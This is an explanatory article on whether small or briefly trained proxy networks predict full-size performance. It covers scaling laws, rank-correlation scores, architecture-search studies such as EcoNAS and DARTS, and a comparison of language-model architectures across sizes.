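# Can small proxy networks predict how full-size networks will perform?

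## What a proxy network is and what it is asked to predict

A proxy model is a small or briefly trained neural network that developers use to make decisions about a larger one, the target model. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Before training starts, developers must choose a training recipe: the architecture (which layers the network has and how they connect), the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters based on errors), and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment). With proxies, developers can try dozens of recipes for less than the cost of one full-size run.

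Researchers use proxy networks mainly because training full-size networks is expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observed that developers can typically afford to train a large language model only once, so they need good settings beforehand. A frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, according to König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Image researchers faced the problem earlier. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reported that an automated search takes thousands of GPU-days if it trains every candidate architecture in full. Proxies have not made research cheap overall, however. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, point out that experiments now account for more of the cost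 of developing a model than the final training run does.

### Ways to shrink a run

Developers can cut a network's width, the number of units or channels in each layer, or its depth, the number of layers. Halving the depth leaves half the parameters, while halving the width leaves about a quarter, because a typical layer connects every incoming unit to every outgoing one. Developers can also keep the network unchanged and train it for fewer steps, on a sample of the data, or, for images, on smaller pictures. *Neural Architecture Search* lists all of these as standard ways to save computation. In language modelling, where training usually passes over each text once, training for fewer steps is the same as training on less data, and König and colleagues call it under-training when the network keeps all its parameters.

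Training a language model takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A proxy with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens therefore needs about a hundredth of the computation.

Two proxies that use the same amount of compute can differ in how well they predict full-size performance. *EcoNAS* (2020), a study of image classifiers, separately varied the number of channels, image resolution, passes over the data and number of training images, and found that reducing channels preserved the ranking of candidate networks more reliably than reducing resolution. A proxy also comes with a rule, explicit or not, for adjusting the hyperparameters to its size, because a learning rate that suits a network of 10 million parameters may be wrong for one of 10 billion.

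Developers sometimes replace the measurement as well as the network. For example, they may measure error on held-out text when they care about performance on exam questions. König and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, because the substitute measurement may track something other than the ability in question, even in a full-size network.

### The scaling law

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.66 corresponds to a typical probability of one in 39 for the right token, and a loss of 1.97 corresponds to one in 7.

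Loss falls with size in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is partly unpredictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of finite size falls short of the ideal. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for having seen only $D$ tokens, in a finite number of training steps. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five numbers come from fitting the formula to finished runs of one recipe, and they can differ for another architecture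 or body of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of those runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They obtained $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. For a proxy with 70 million parameters and 1.4 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.90 + 0.94 = 3.66. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their law, has a thousand times as many parameters and was trained on a thousand times as many tokens, which takes a million times the compute. Its predicted loss is 1.97. The two penalties, which make up the reducible part of the loss, fall from 1.84 to just under 0.16, or from half of the total to 8 percent. Recipes with the same irreducible loss can differ only in the reducible part, so gaps between them normally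 narrow with scale even when their order stays the same.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says the formula is easy to interpret, but often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula matches Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for held-out runs get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widens.

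### Loss, winner, setting

Developers use proxies to predict three things: the target's loss, which recipe will perform best at target scale, and the best value of a particular setting. People often confuse these predictions and cite evidence for one in support of another.

To predict a full-size network's loss, researchers train several proxies of increasing size, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate. This can work very well within one recipe. König and colleagues cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute. They add that such predictions often fail between recipes, and that several groups found their scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

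Predicting the winner is easier in one way, because only the order of the forecasts matters, not their level. A shrunken network nearly always does worse than the full one, but *Neural Architecture Search* notes that this bias may be harmless as long as the relative ranking stays stable. If every forecast is too high by 0.3, the ranking is still perfect. But good recipes tend to have similar scores, and forecasts accurate to 0.02, though excellent for budgeting, cannot separate two recipes that differ by 0.01. Small forecasting errors are therefore poor evidence that a method makes good decisions. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier work, in which researchers would build one large model with the chosen data, see that it performed impressively, and never learn how the rejected data would have done.

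Researchers usually pick a winner in one of two ways. They can train every candidate at a single small size and take the best, assuming that the ranking stays the same at the target scale. Or they can train every candidate at several sizes, fit a scaling law to each, and compare the values extrapolated to the target scale. Extrapolation can in principle predict a change in the ranking, but it requires more runs and the fits can introduce errors.

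The best value of a setting is hard to predict from a proxy because it can change with scale. The best learning rate, for example, usually falls as models grow, so a developer who measures it perfectly on the proxy and copies it to the target will usually set it too high. The developer needs either a way of building networks that keeps the best value the same across scales or a formula for how it changes.

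The most serious known case concerns how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each, and concluded that the large language models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They blamed the earlier advice partly on a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of the runs, and noted that many of those runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The mistake was hard to detect in small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the two rules are similarly efficient within the range Kaplan's team tested and differ only at larger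 scales.

An error in fitting Hoffmann's formula shows the difference between predicting loss and predicting the best settings. The team averaged errors over runs when it should have summed them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla with the original constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones, which is close enough for most purposes. But Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, based on two other methods. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a formula that is almost right about the loss can still misplace the minimum by a factor of three or more.

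### Scoring a ranking

To find out whether proxies pick winners, someone has to train the same candidates at both scales and compare the two orders. Three scores are common. Take five invented networks, P to T, with these losses:

| Network | Proxy loss | Proxy rank | Target loss | Target rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.41 | 1 | 2.63 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 3.44 | 2 | 2.58 | 1 | 1 |
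| R | 3.47 | 3 | 2.60 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 3.52 | 4 | 2.66 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 3.60 | 5 | 2.71 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho measures how far the candidates move between the two lists. With $m$ candidates, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$, the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

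The squares here add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs on which the two lists agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Five networks form ten pairs. The lists agree on eight and disagree on two (P against Q and P against R), so tau is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* defines the same quantity in different notation. Tau also ranges from −1 to 1.

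Decision accuracy, the simplest of the three, is the share of pairs in which the candidate that the proxy runs favour also wins at target scale, here eight out of ten, or 80 percent. Magnusson and colleagues use it to compare training data, and determine the true winner of each pair by averaging three full-size runs. They describe the score as "nearly equivalent to Kendall's τ" on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are no ties, tau is exactly twice the decision accuracy minus one. Random guessing would average 50 percent, so an accuracy of 80 percent is less impressive than it may sound, and the corresponding tau of 0.6 is perhaps a better guide to how well the proxy does.

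Rho can change while tau stays the same. Suppose that P had swapped places with Q, and S with T, while R stayed put. There would again be two wrong pairs, so tau would remain 0.6 and decision accuracy 80 percent, but rho would rise to 0.8 because no network would have moved more than one place. One long fall lowers rho more than two short ones do. None of these scores measures how much worse the loss is when a developer picks the wrong network from a pair. In the table, a developer who trusts the proxies builds P, whose loss is 0.05 higher than Q's. This difference is called the regret.

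### A reversal without any noise

It is tempting to trust a proxy experiment when the gap it shows is large and repeatable. An invented pair of recipes shows why that is not enough. Let $n$ be the number of parameters in units of 10 million, and suppose that each recipe gets as much data as it can use, so that only the size term matters:

$$L_1 = 1.8 + 1.50\,n^{-0.20} \qquad\qquad L_2 = 1.8 + 1.65\,n^{-0.23}$$

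| Parameters | Loss, recipe 1 | Loss, recipe 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million ($n$ = 1) | 3.300 | 3.450 | recipe 1, by 0.150 |
| 100 million ($n$ = 10) | 2.746 | 2.772 | recipe 1, by 0.025 |
| 1 billion ($n$ = 100) | 2.397 | 2.372 | recipe 2, by 0.025 |
| 10 billion ($n$ = 1000) | 2.177 | 2.137 | recipe 2, by 0.040 |

The curves cross where $1.65/1.50 = n^{0.03}$, near $n = 24$, or 240 million parameters. This pair is a ranking reversal, meaning that one recipe wins at small scale and the other at full scale. The formulas contain no randomness, so a team that repeated the comparison at 10 million parameters would find recipe 1 ahead by 0.15 every time, and would confidently but wrongly conclude that recipe 1 is also better at full scale.

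Measured in model size, recipe 2's lead of 0.04 at 10 billion parameters is larger than recipe 1's lead of 0.15 at 10 million, because the same reduction in loss requires a larger proportional increase in size for larger models. At 10 million parameters, recipe 2 could make up its deficit by growing to 15 million, or 1.5 times its size. Recipe 1 would need 17.5 billion parameters, or 1.75 times as many, to match recipe 2 at 10 billion.

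A second proxy size could have hinted at the reversal through the ratio between the two recipes' losses, after subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.8 from each. With equal exponents, this ratio would stay at 1.10. Here it drops to 1.03 at 100 million parameters and passes below 1 at the crossing. The gap between the losses also shrinks from 10 to 100 million parameters, but it is a weaker sign because it would shrink even if the order never changed. If both recipes had the exponent 0.20, the gap would still have fallen from 0.150 to 0.095 and kept falling. In practice the irreducible loss is unknown, and an error in estimating it distorts the ratio. This is one reason why extrapolating from small runs is less reliable than the algebra suggests.

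Only experiments can show how often real recipes differ in their exponents. Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at sizes from 1.6 million to a little under 30 million parameters. One was the Transformer, today's standard architecture, and the other was the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a moderate loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. The exponents evidently differ, but the Transformer led throughout, so the ranking did not change. Most of the other changes they examined, including newer activation functions, newer normalization and a different optimizer, left the exponent about the same. That is encouraging for proxies, because the loss curves of two recipes with the same exponent and the same irreducible loss never cross. However, the range of sizes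 was narrow. Across it, a difference in exponent like the one in the invented example would shift the ratio of reducible losses by only about 9 percent, which might be detectable, but only in a careful experiment.

Besides crossing curves, poor tuning, noise and overly hard tests can make proxies rank recipes wrongly. A recipe may lose only because its learning rate suits it badly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), lowering the proxies' learning rates raised the rank correlation between proxies and targets from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Magnusson and colleagues found that even at a billion parameters, task accuracy varies between runs that differ only in their random starting point and data order, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. On a test where small models score no better than guessing, the proxies' order is due to chance, even if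 the test separates the targets well.

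## Narrower and shallower networks in the search for image classifiers

Image researchers came to depend on proxies through neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. A search program proposes candidate architectures, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to propose next. According to *EcoNAS*, the early systems NASNet and AmoebaNet evaluated 45,000 and 20,000 candidates, using 1,800 and 3,150 GPU-days respectively. They needed this much computation even though the candidates were small networks trained only briefly.

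The searches were feasible because researchers had switched from searching for whole networks to searching for a cell, a small building block that they could copy and stack. A cell has a handful of nodes. Each node takes two earlier outputs, applies an operation to each and adds the results. The operation may be a convolution (a small learned filter that slides over the picture), pooling (taking the average or maximum of each patch), or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The search chooses each node's inputs and operations. It usually designs a normal cell, which keeps the height and width of the picture, and a reduction cell, which halves them. A typical network for small pictures has three stacks of $N$ normal cells with a reduction cell between consecutive stacks, for a total of $3N+2$ cells.

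Cells make it easy to build a proxy. The program scores each cell in a small network that has few copies of the cell and few channels, and the developer then builds the full-size network with more copies of the best cell and more channels. DARTS, an influential search method from 2018, used 8 cells and 16 initial channels for the search, and 20 cells and 36 channels for the final network. Developers who did this assumed that the best cell in the small network would also be the best, or nearly the best, in the large one.

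### Fewer channels, better agreement

*EcoNAS* was the first systematic test of that assumption. The team generated 50 networks with random cells and trained each on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. In the full setting, the networks had 20 cells and 36 initial channels, and trained on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels for 600 epochs (passes over the training data). The team then trained the same networks in 200 reduced settings, with 36, 24, 18, 12 or 8 channels, pictures 32, 24, 16, 12 or 8 pixels wide, 30 to 120 epochs, and all the training pictures or a random sample. For each setting, it computed Spearman's rho between the reduced and the full results.

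The proxy ranked one pair of networks in the wrong order. After 600 epochs, network A classified 95.27 percent of pictures correctly and network B 94.58 percent. After 30 epochs, B led by 86.21 percent to 82.42 percent, a gap more than five times as large as the one at 600 epochs. The short and long runs both used the full width and full resolution, so the reversal came from the shorter run and the other changes to training that went with it.

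Longer training helped, with most of the gain between 30 and 60 epochs. For a given number of training steps, showing the network all the pictures a few times worked better than showing it a sample of them many times. Lower resolution usually reduced rho, but fewer channels usually raised it. This is odd, because a network with 8 channels is less like the target than one with 24 and needs less computation.

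The team's hypothesis is that narrower proxies rank candidates better because they overfit less, meaning that they learn fewer peculiarities of the training pictures that do not help with new ones. If candidates overfit to different degrees in a short run, their scores partly reflect a weakness that may matter less in the full run. The evidence is a correlation across settings. Narrower networks had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and settings with a smaller gap tended to have a higher rho. The set-up makes the hypothesis more plausible, because only the full runs used path dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off connections during training. The reduced runs left it out because the team found that they ranked networks better without it, so wide proxies lacked this protection. Narrowing may not improve the ranking where data are so plentiful that networks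 hardly overfit.

The team chose a proxy with 8 channels, 8-pixel pictures, all the data and 60 epochs. They estimate that each epoch needs about 1/256 of the arithmetic of a full-size one, so the whole proxy run needs about a quarter of the arithmetic of one full-size epoch. The table compares this proxy with others.

| Proxy | Channels | Picture width | Cells | Epochs | Rho | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error of chosen network |
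|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet's | 36 | 32 | 8 | 20 | 0.65 | 21 | 3.20% |
| AmoebaNet's | 24 | 32 | 8 | 25 | 0.70 | 3,150 | 3.34% |
| Very small, shorter training | 8 | 8 | 20 | 35 | 0.74 | 12 | 2.94% |
| Small, half the pictures | 12 | 16 | 20 | 60 | 0.79 | 12 | 2.85% |
| EcoNAS's choice | 8 | 8 | 20 | 60 | 0.85 | 8 | 2.62% |

The AmoebaNet row comes from that system's own search. The other rows come from the EcoNAS search program, including the one with NASNet's proxy, which is why that search took far fewer than 1,800 GPU-days.

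The older proxies kept most of the width and all of the resolution, but used fewer cells and epochs. The team found that using only 8 cells made the ranking worse, and that even 30 epochs were too few, while the older proxies trained for only 20 or 25. NASNet's proxy needed roughly 30 times as much computation as EcoNAS's and ranked networks less accurately.

Small differences in accuracy between training runs could have distorted these correlations. The team recomputed rho while ignoring differences below 0.15 percentage points, and the new values had a correlation of 0.96 with the old ones. But the team trained all widths at the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wide proxies would have done better with their own tuning.

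### Staged screening

EcoNAS screens candidates in stages, because a single proxy uses as much compute on a weak candidate as on a promising one. In each cycle, the program makes 16 new networks by altering existing ones and trains them for 20 epochs. The best eight in the 20-epoch pool get another 20 epochs, and the best four in the 40-epoch pool get 20 more. Training continues from the saved parameters, so no stage repeats earlier work. After the search, the team retrains only the top five candidates at full size.

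If every cycle runs this way, a new network gets 35 epochs on average. The third row of the table is therefore a fair comparison, because there the program gave every candidate 35 epochs, for the same total. That search ended with an error of 2.94 percent instead of 2.62. Each figure comes from a single search, so a second search could change either.

EcoNAS used 8 GPU-days for its search and AmoebaNet used 3,150, but the better proxy accounts for only part of this nearly 400-fold reduction. EcoNAS evaluated about 1,000 candidates and AmoebaNet 20,000, so a factor of 20 comes from trying fewer networks. The other factor of 20 comes from using less GPU time on each one. The network EcoNAS found was about as good as AmoebaNet's best, which had an error of 2.55 percent.

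A more reliable proxy also means fewer networks need retraining at full size after the search. The team found that proxies with a higher rho placed more of the true top ten networks in their own top 15 or top 20. NASNet's developers had retrained 250 finalists at full size to find the best one.

### The depth gap

EcoNAS varied width over a wide range but kept 20 cells in its own proxies. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) studied depth, looking at what happens when DARTS searches with 8 cells and then builds a network with 20.

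DARTS does not train candidates one at a time. It trains a supernet, a single network in which every possible connection computes all the candidate operations at once and outputs their weighted average:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the connection, $o(x)$ is the output of one operation, and $\alpha_o$ is a number that sets how much that operation counts. Training adjusts the ordinary parameters on half of the training pictures and the $\alpha$ values on the other half. At the end, the program keeps only the two strongest incoming connections of each node, with the strongest operation on each. DARTS searched in a shallow network because a supernet holds every option in memory at once, and memory use grows with the number of cells.

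Chen, Xie and colleagues ran the DARTS search several times and found that it tended to produce cells with shallow connections. The nodes in these cells mostly connect directly to the cell's inputs and run in parallel, whereas a deep cell chains them one after another. In a longer version of the study, *Progressive DARTS* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019), they counted seven of the eight connections in a DARTS cell as shallow.

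Their explanation is that shallow networks learn faster at first. The $\alpha$ values grow for whatever reduces the loss soonest, so a short search favors cells with short paths. The final network trains for 600 epochs, which is long enough for a longer chain of operations to become useful. If they are right, short training causes the problem as much as having few cells does. EcoNAS's networks A and B may be a similar case, since the one that learned faster performed worse in the end.

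The remedy is to deepen the supernet during the search, from 5 cells to 11 and then 17. To make room in memory, the program drops the weakest operations at each step, going from eight per connection to five and then three. As the supernet deepened, skip connections began to displace other operations. The gradient, which determines how each part of a network is adjusted in training, passes through a skip connection at full strength, while the team found that convolutions multiplied it by only 0.001 to 0.01. Skip connections therefore gain weight early, although they have no parameters to learn. The team randomly blocked them early in each stage and allowed at most two in the finished cell.

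With these changes, the search took 0.3 GPU-days, and the cell it found had an error of 2.50 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.00 percent for the simpler version of DARTS and 2.76 percent for the more elaborate one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the error fell from 26.7 to 24.4 percent.

A control in the longer paper suggests that depth does not explain all of the 0.50-point gain over simple DARTS. With the supernet held at 8 cells and only the list of operations shrinking, the error was 2.70 percent, so at least 0.30 points of the gain did not require a deeper search network. Three further searches with the full method and slightly weaker blocking of skip connections averaged 2.65 percent, only 0.05 points better than the control, which leaves very little of the gain to attribute to depth. Depth has a clearer effect on the shape of the cells than on final accuracy.

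The longer paper also reports how often connections kept the same top operation as the network was deepened. Of 14 connections, an average of 5.3 did so from 5 cells to 11, and 6.7 from 11 cells to 17. Picking at random from the operations still available would have given 2.8 and 4.7, so the preferences at one depth only modestly predicted those at the next. Without a repeat at constant depth, however, it is unclear how much of the change was due to depth and how much to the randomness of the search.

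### Width against depth

Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, compared removing channels with removing layers. They used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of the fully trained accuracy of all 15,625 cells in a small search space, so they could check a proxy's ranking without training the target networks. Their proxies were supernets, in which all candidates share one set of parameters. On CIFAR-10, removing channels had little effect on how well the proxy ranking agreed with the true ranking, while removing layers made the agreement less reliable. This supports what EcoNAS and the DARTS studies together suggest, using a different method from either.

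Developers have reason to be careful with very narrow proxies when there are many classes. On two collections with 100 and 120 classes, Ning and colleagues found that wider supernets ranked the candidates better. They suspect the last layer is the cause, because with 16 initial channels, every candidate has only 64 numbers per picture with which to choose among 100 or more classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, widening the supernet beyond the target's own width made the ranking worse. EcoNAS provides a mild counterexample from ImageNet, where halving the channels and the resolution for a different search method led to a network with an error of 23.2 percent in 4 GPU-days, compared with 23.3 percent in 8 GPU-days at the original settings.

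An earlier experiment seems to contradict EcoNAS, but it is weak evidence against narrow proxies because it did not measure rank agreement. In *Joint Neural Architecture Search and Quantization*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2018) searched for cells together with the numerical precision of each cell's parameters. They ran the search once with 16 initial channels and once with the final 36, at the same depth, and called the small proxy "a bit harmful". With 36 channels, the average score of the surviving candidates rose faster and their scores became similar sooner. But wider networks are usually more accurate whatever their cells, as the team acknowledges, so a higher average does not show that the search chose better cells. Faster convergence does not show this either, since a search can converge quickly on the wrong cell.

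When these studies were done, limited memory forced researchers to search with smaller networks than they built. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, note that current GPUs make larger supernets feasible, and argue that tests of search methods should search and build at the same size. They created three versions of the DARTS search space, each with about a million parameters. The wide version had 4 cells and 18 initial channels, the deep one had 16 cells and 7 channels, and the third had a single, more complex cell with 26 channels. Seven search methods each chose a cell in each version. The team trained every chosen network with nine combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best result, so that a poorly suited learning rate would not determine the ranking.

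The order of the seven methods still changed with the shape of the network. Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with three different lists of allowed operations. Their published accuracies give a rho between the wide and deep versions of 0.32, −0.11 and −0.29 for the three lists, with the same list used in both versions. With only seven methods, none of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that how methods rank in a network of one shape is a poor guide to how they rank in another, even at equal size. Because it ranks search methods and not cells, it does not directly show that a cell chosen in a wide network would fail in a deep one.

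Other recent work keeps the network at full size and shortens the training instead. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) searched NAS-Bench-201 using scores from only 5 epochs of training, then checked the most promising candidates with full training. With the same total budget of epochs, this consistently beat a search with full training on the two datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-10, full training gradually did better as the budget grew, because the 5-epoch scores were biased and a larger budget did not remove the bias.

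### Ordering the best candidates

A rank correlation over a whole search space gives equal weight to every pair of networks, including pairs that developers have no need to compare. Any reasonable proxy can separate a broken network from a good one, but developers have to choose among the good ones. The starkest results on this point come from training-free scores, which rate a network before it is trained. One such score sums the sizes of the gradients on a single batch of images. Another, the Zen-score, measures how strongly the output of a randomly initialized network reacts to small changes in its input.

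*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared about ten of these scores with two trivial ones, the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations. No training-free score was consistently better than counting parameters. Among the networks in the top 5 percent by true accuracy, nearly all the correlations dropped sharply, including those of the trivial scores. The Zen-score's correlation did not drop sharply on NAS-Bench-201, but the score was still not a good way to choose a network. On the 100-class collection, the network with the highest Zen-score reached 68.10 percent accuracy, while the one with the most parameters reached 71.11 percent and the best in the table reached 73.51 percent. The network chosen by the gradient score reached 60.02 percent.

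Any proxy, trained or not, would show part of this drop, because good networks have similar accuracies. Suppose proxy scores and true accuracies both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.85, about EcoNAS's best value. Among the true top 5 percent of networks, the correlation would be only about 0.5. EcoNAS measured its 0.85 on random networks, but the later cycles of a search mostly compare good ones, so the figure probably overstates the proxy's accuracy at the stage where it matters most.

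The rest of the drop may not carry over to small trained networks. Even brief training gives some evidence of how well a network learns, which training-free scores don't measure, and parameter counts are little help once all the remaining candidates are large. The nearest evidence on trained proxies comes from Ning and colleagues, whose supernets were better at identifying the worst 5 percent of networks than the best 5 percent in four of five search spaces. On NAS-Bench-201, their supernet had a rho of 0.91, but its top 5 percent contained only 47 percent of the true top 5 percent. It was still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because the best network among its top 0.5 percent ranked in the true top 0.2 percent.

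Ranking candidates by their loss in the supernet instead of their accuracy also helped. When Ning and colleagues did this in the much larger DARTS search space, the share of true top networks in the supernet's top 5 percent rose from 13.8 to 31.0 percent, with no extra training. Accuracy counts only right answers, while loss reflects how much probability the network gave to the right class, so loss separates candidates with nearly equal accuracy.

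Staged screening now often starts with training-free scores and adds a little training where those scores are weakest. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first ranks every candidate by a consensus of five such scores. It then trains about 6 percent of the candidates for a few epochs, with roughly 1 percent of the compute of full training, and uses the early learning curves to correct the ranking of the rest. On NAS-Bench-201 the correction raised rho only from 0.927 to 0.946, but the best network the method found on the 100-class collection reached 73.32 percent accuracy, within 0.05 points of the best available.

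## Ten language-model architectures compared from 15 million to 40 billion parameters

Language models can differ more deeply than the image classifiers in a cell search, which are all built from the same set of operations. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether language-model architectures keep the same ranking when their size changes. They trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to about 40 billion parameters. Their baseline was the Transformer, whose central operation, attention, lets each token gather information from other tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens are. The models had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The team refers to ten architectures, although the main results cover twelve designs.

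The team trained every model for $2^{19}$ (524,288) steps on C4, a collection of English web text, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They then fine-tuned each model for 100,000 steps, training it further on the tasks they would test it on. These were a mixture of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. Most designs came in five sizes. The standard Transformer had 16 million (tiny), 60 million, 223 million, 738 million and 2.9 billion (XL) parameters.

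### The ranking at five sizes

These are the pretraining losses, with a dash where the main results have no model of that size.

| Architecture | What it changes | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | (baseline) | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | Averages several predictions for each token | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
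| GLU-Transformer | Adds multiplicative gates to the feed-forward layers | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Switch Transformer | Sends each token to one of many "expert" sub-networks | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Evolved Transformer | Adds convolutions in a layout from an automated search | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same parameters in successive layers | 2.73 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.67 | – |
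| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the text as it passes through the encoder | 2.58 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes tokens in the encoder with fixed learned weights | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Lightweight convolutions | Replaces attention with small filters | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Dynamic convolutions | Replaces attention with filters that vary by token | 2.46 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 1.82 | – |
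| Performer | Approximates attention at a cost proportional to text length | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |
| ALBERT | Shares parameters across all layers, encoder and decoder | – | 2.36 | 2.28 | 2.20 | – |

The Mixture of Softmaxes beat the standard Transformer at every size, so a developer who had tried only the tiny models would have correctly picked it as the better design. Its lead is less impressive at the two ends of the range, because the tiny version has 27 million parameters to the Transformer's 16 million and the XL version needs 76 percent more arithmetic. At the sizes in between, the two designs need almost the same amount of arithmetic.

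The Evolved Transformer did fall behind the standard model at XL. At the tiny size the two were about level, with the Evolved Transformer at a loss of 2.45 against 2.47 and a SuperGLUE score of 57.1 against 56.9. At XL its loss was 0.06 higher and its SuperGLUE score was 78.3 against 81.5, even though it used 12 percent more arithmetic. But at the tiny size its 0.02 lead in loss was weak evidence that it would do better at XL, and it was already four points behind on SQuAD.

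Performer scaled badly, but its ranking against the standard Transformer did not reverse. Tay and colleagues reported that its loss improved by 2.7 percent from base to large, compared with 8.4 percent for the standard Transformer. Performer already had the highest loss of any architecture at the tiny size, 0.41 above the standard Transformer, and that gap grew to 0.55 by the large size. Testing at the tiny size would have correctly ruled Performer out, though it would have understated the gap at the large size.

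Dynamic convolutions matched the standard Transformer's loss at the tiny size, but at the large size their loss was 0.21 worse and they used more than twice the arithmetic. Someone who compared only the tiny models' losses would have missed this weakness. It was already visible when the tiny models were fine-tuned, with dynamic convolutions scoring 48.9 on SuperGLUE against the Transformer's 56.9.

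Ten designs have both a tiny and a large version, which makes 45 pairs. Three pairs tie in loss at the large size. In 34 of the other 42, the design with the lower loss at the tiny size also has the lower loss at the large size, a decision accuracy of 81 percent. The same count with SuperGLUE scores gives 87 percent. Three of the eight reversals in loss involve the Universal Transformer, whose shape changed with size more than the others'. Its tiny version was half as wide as the tiny standard Transformer, while its large version had feed-forward layers eight times as wide as the large standard model's. In four of the other five reversals, the two tiny models' losses were within 0.08 of each other.

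The top of the ranking changed little between the tiny and XL sizes. Among designs without mixture-of-experts layers, the GLU-Transformer had the lowest loss at the tiny size. At XL, its loss was 0.04 higher than that of the Mixture of Softmaxes, which used 83 percent more arithmetic, so a developer who trusted the tiny models would have given up little performance. The paper is best known for concluding that the best model can change with scale. Its table supports this, but also shows that very small proxies ranked these designs fairly well.

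### Slopes and levels

Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's results and compared the slopes. For pretraining performance against compute, the standard Transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. GLU had 0.49, the Mixture of Softmaxes 0.43, Performer 0.25 and ALBERT 0.08. They concluded that the standard Transformer scales best, even though it is not the best at each size.

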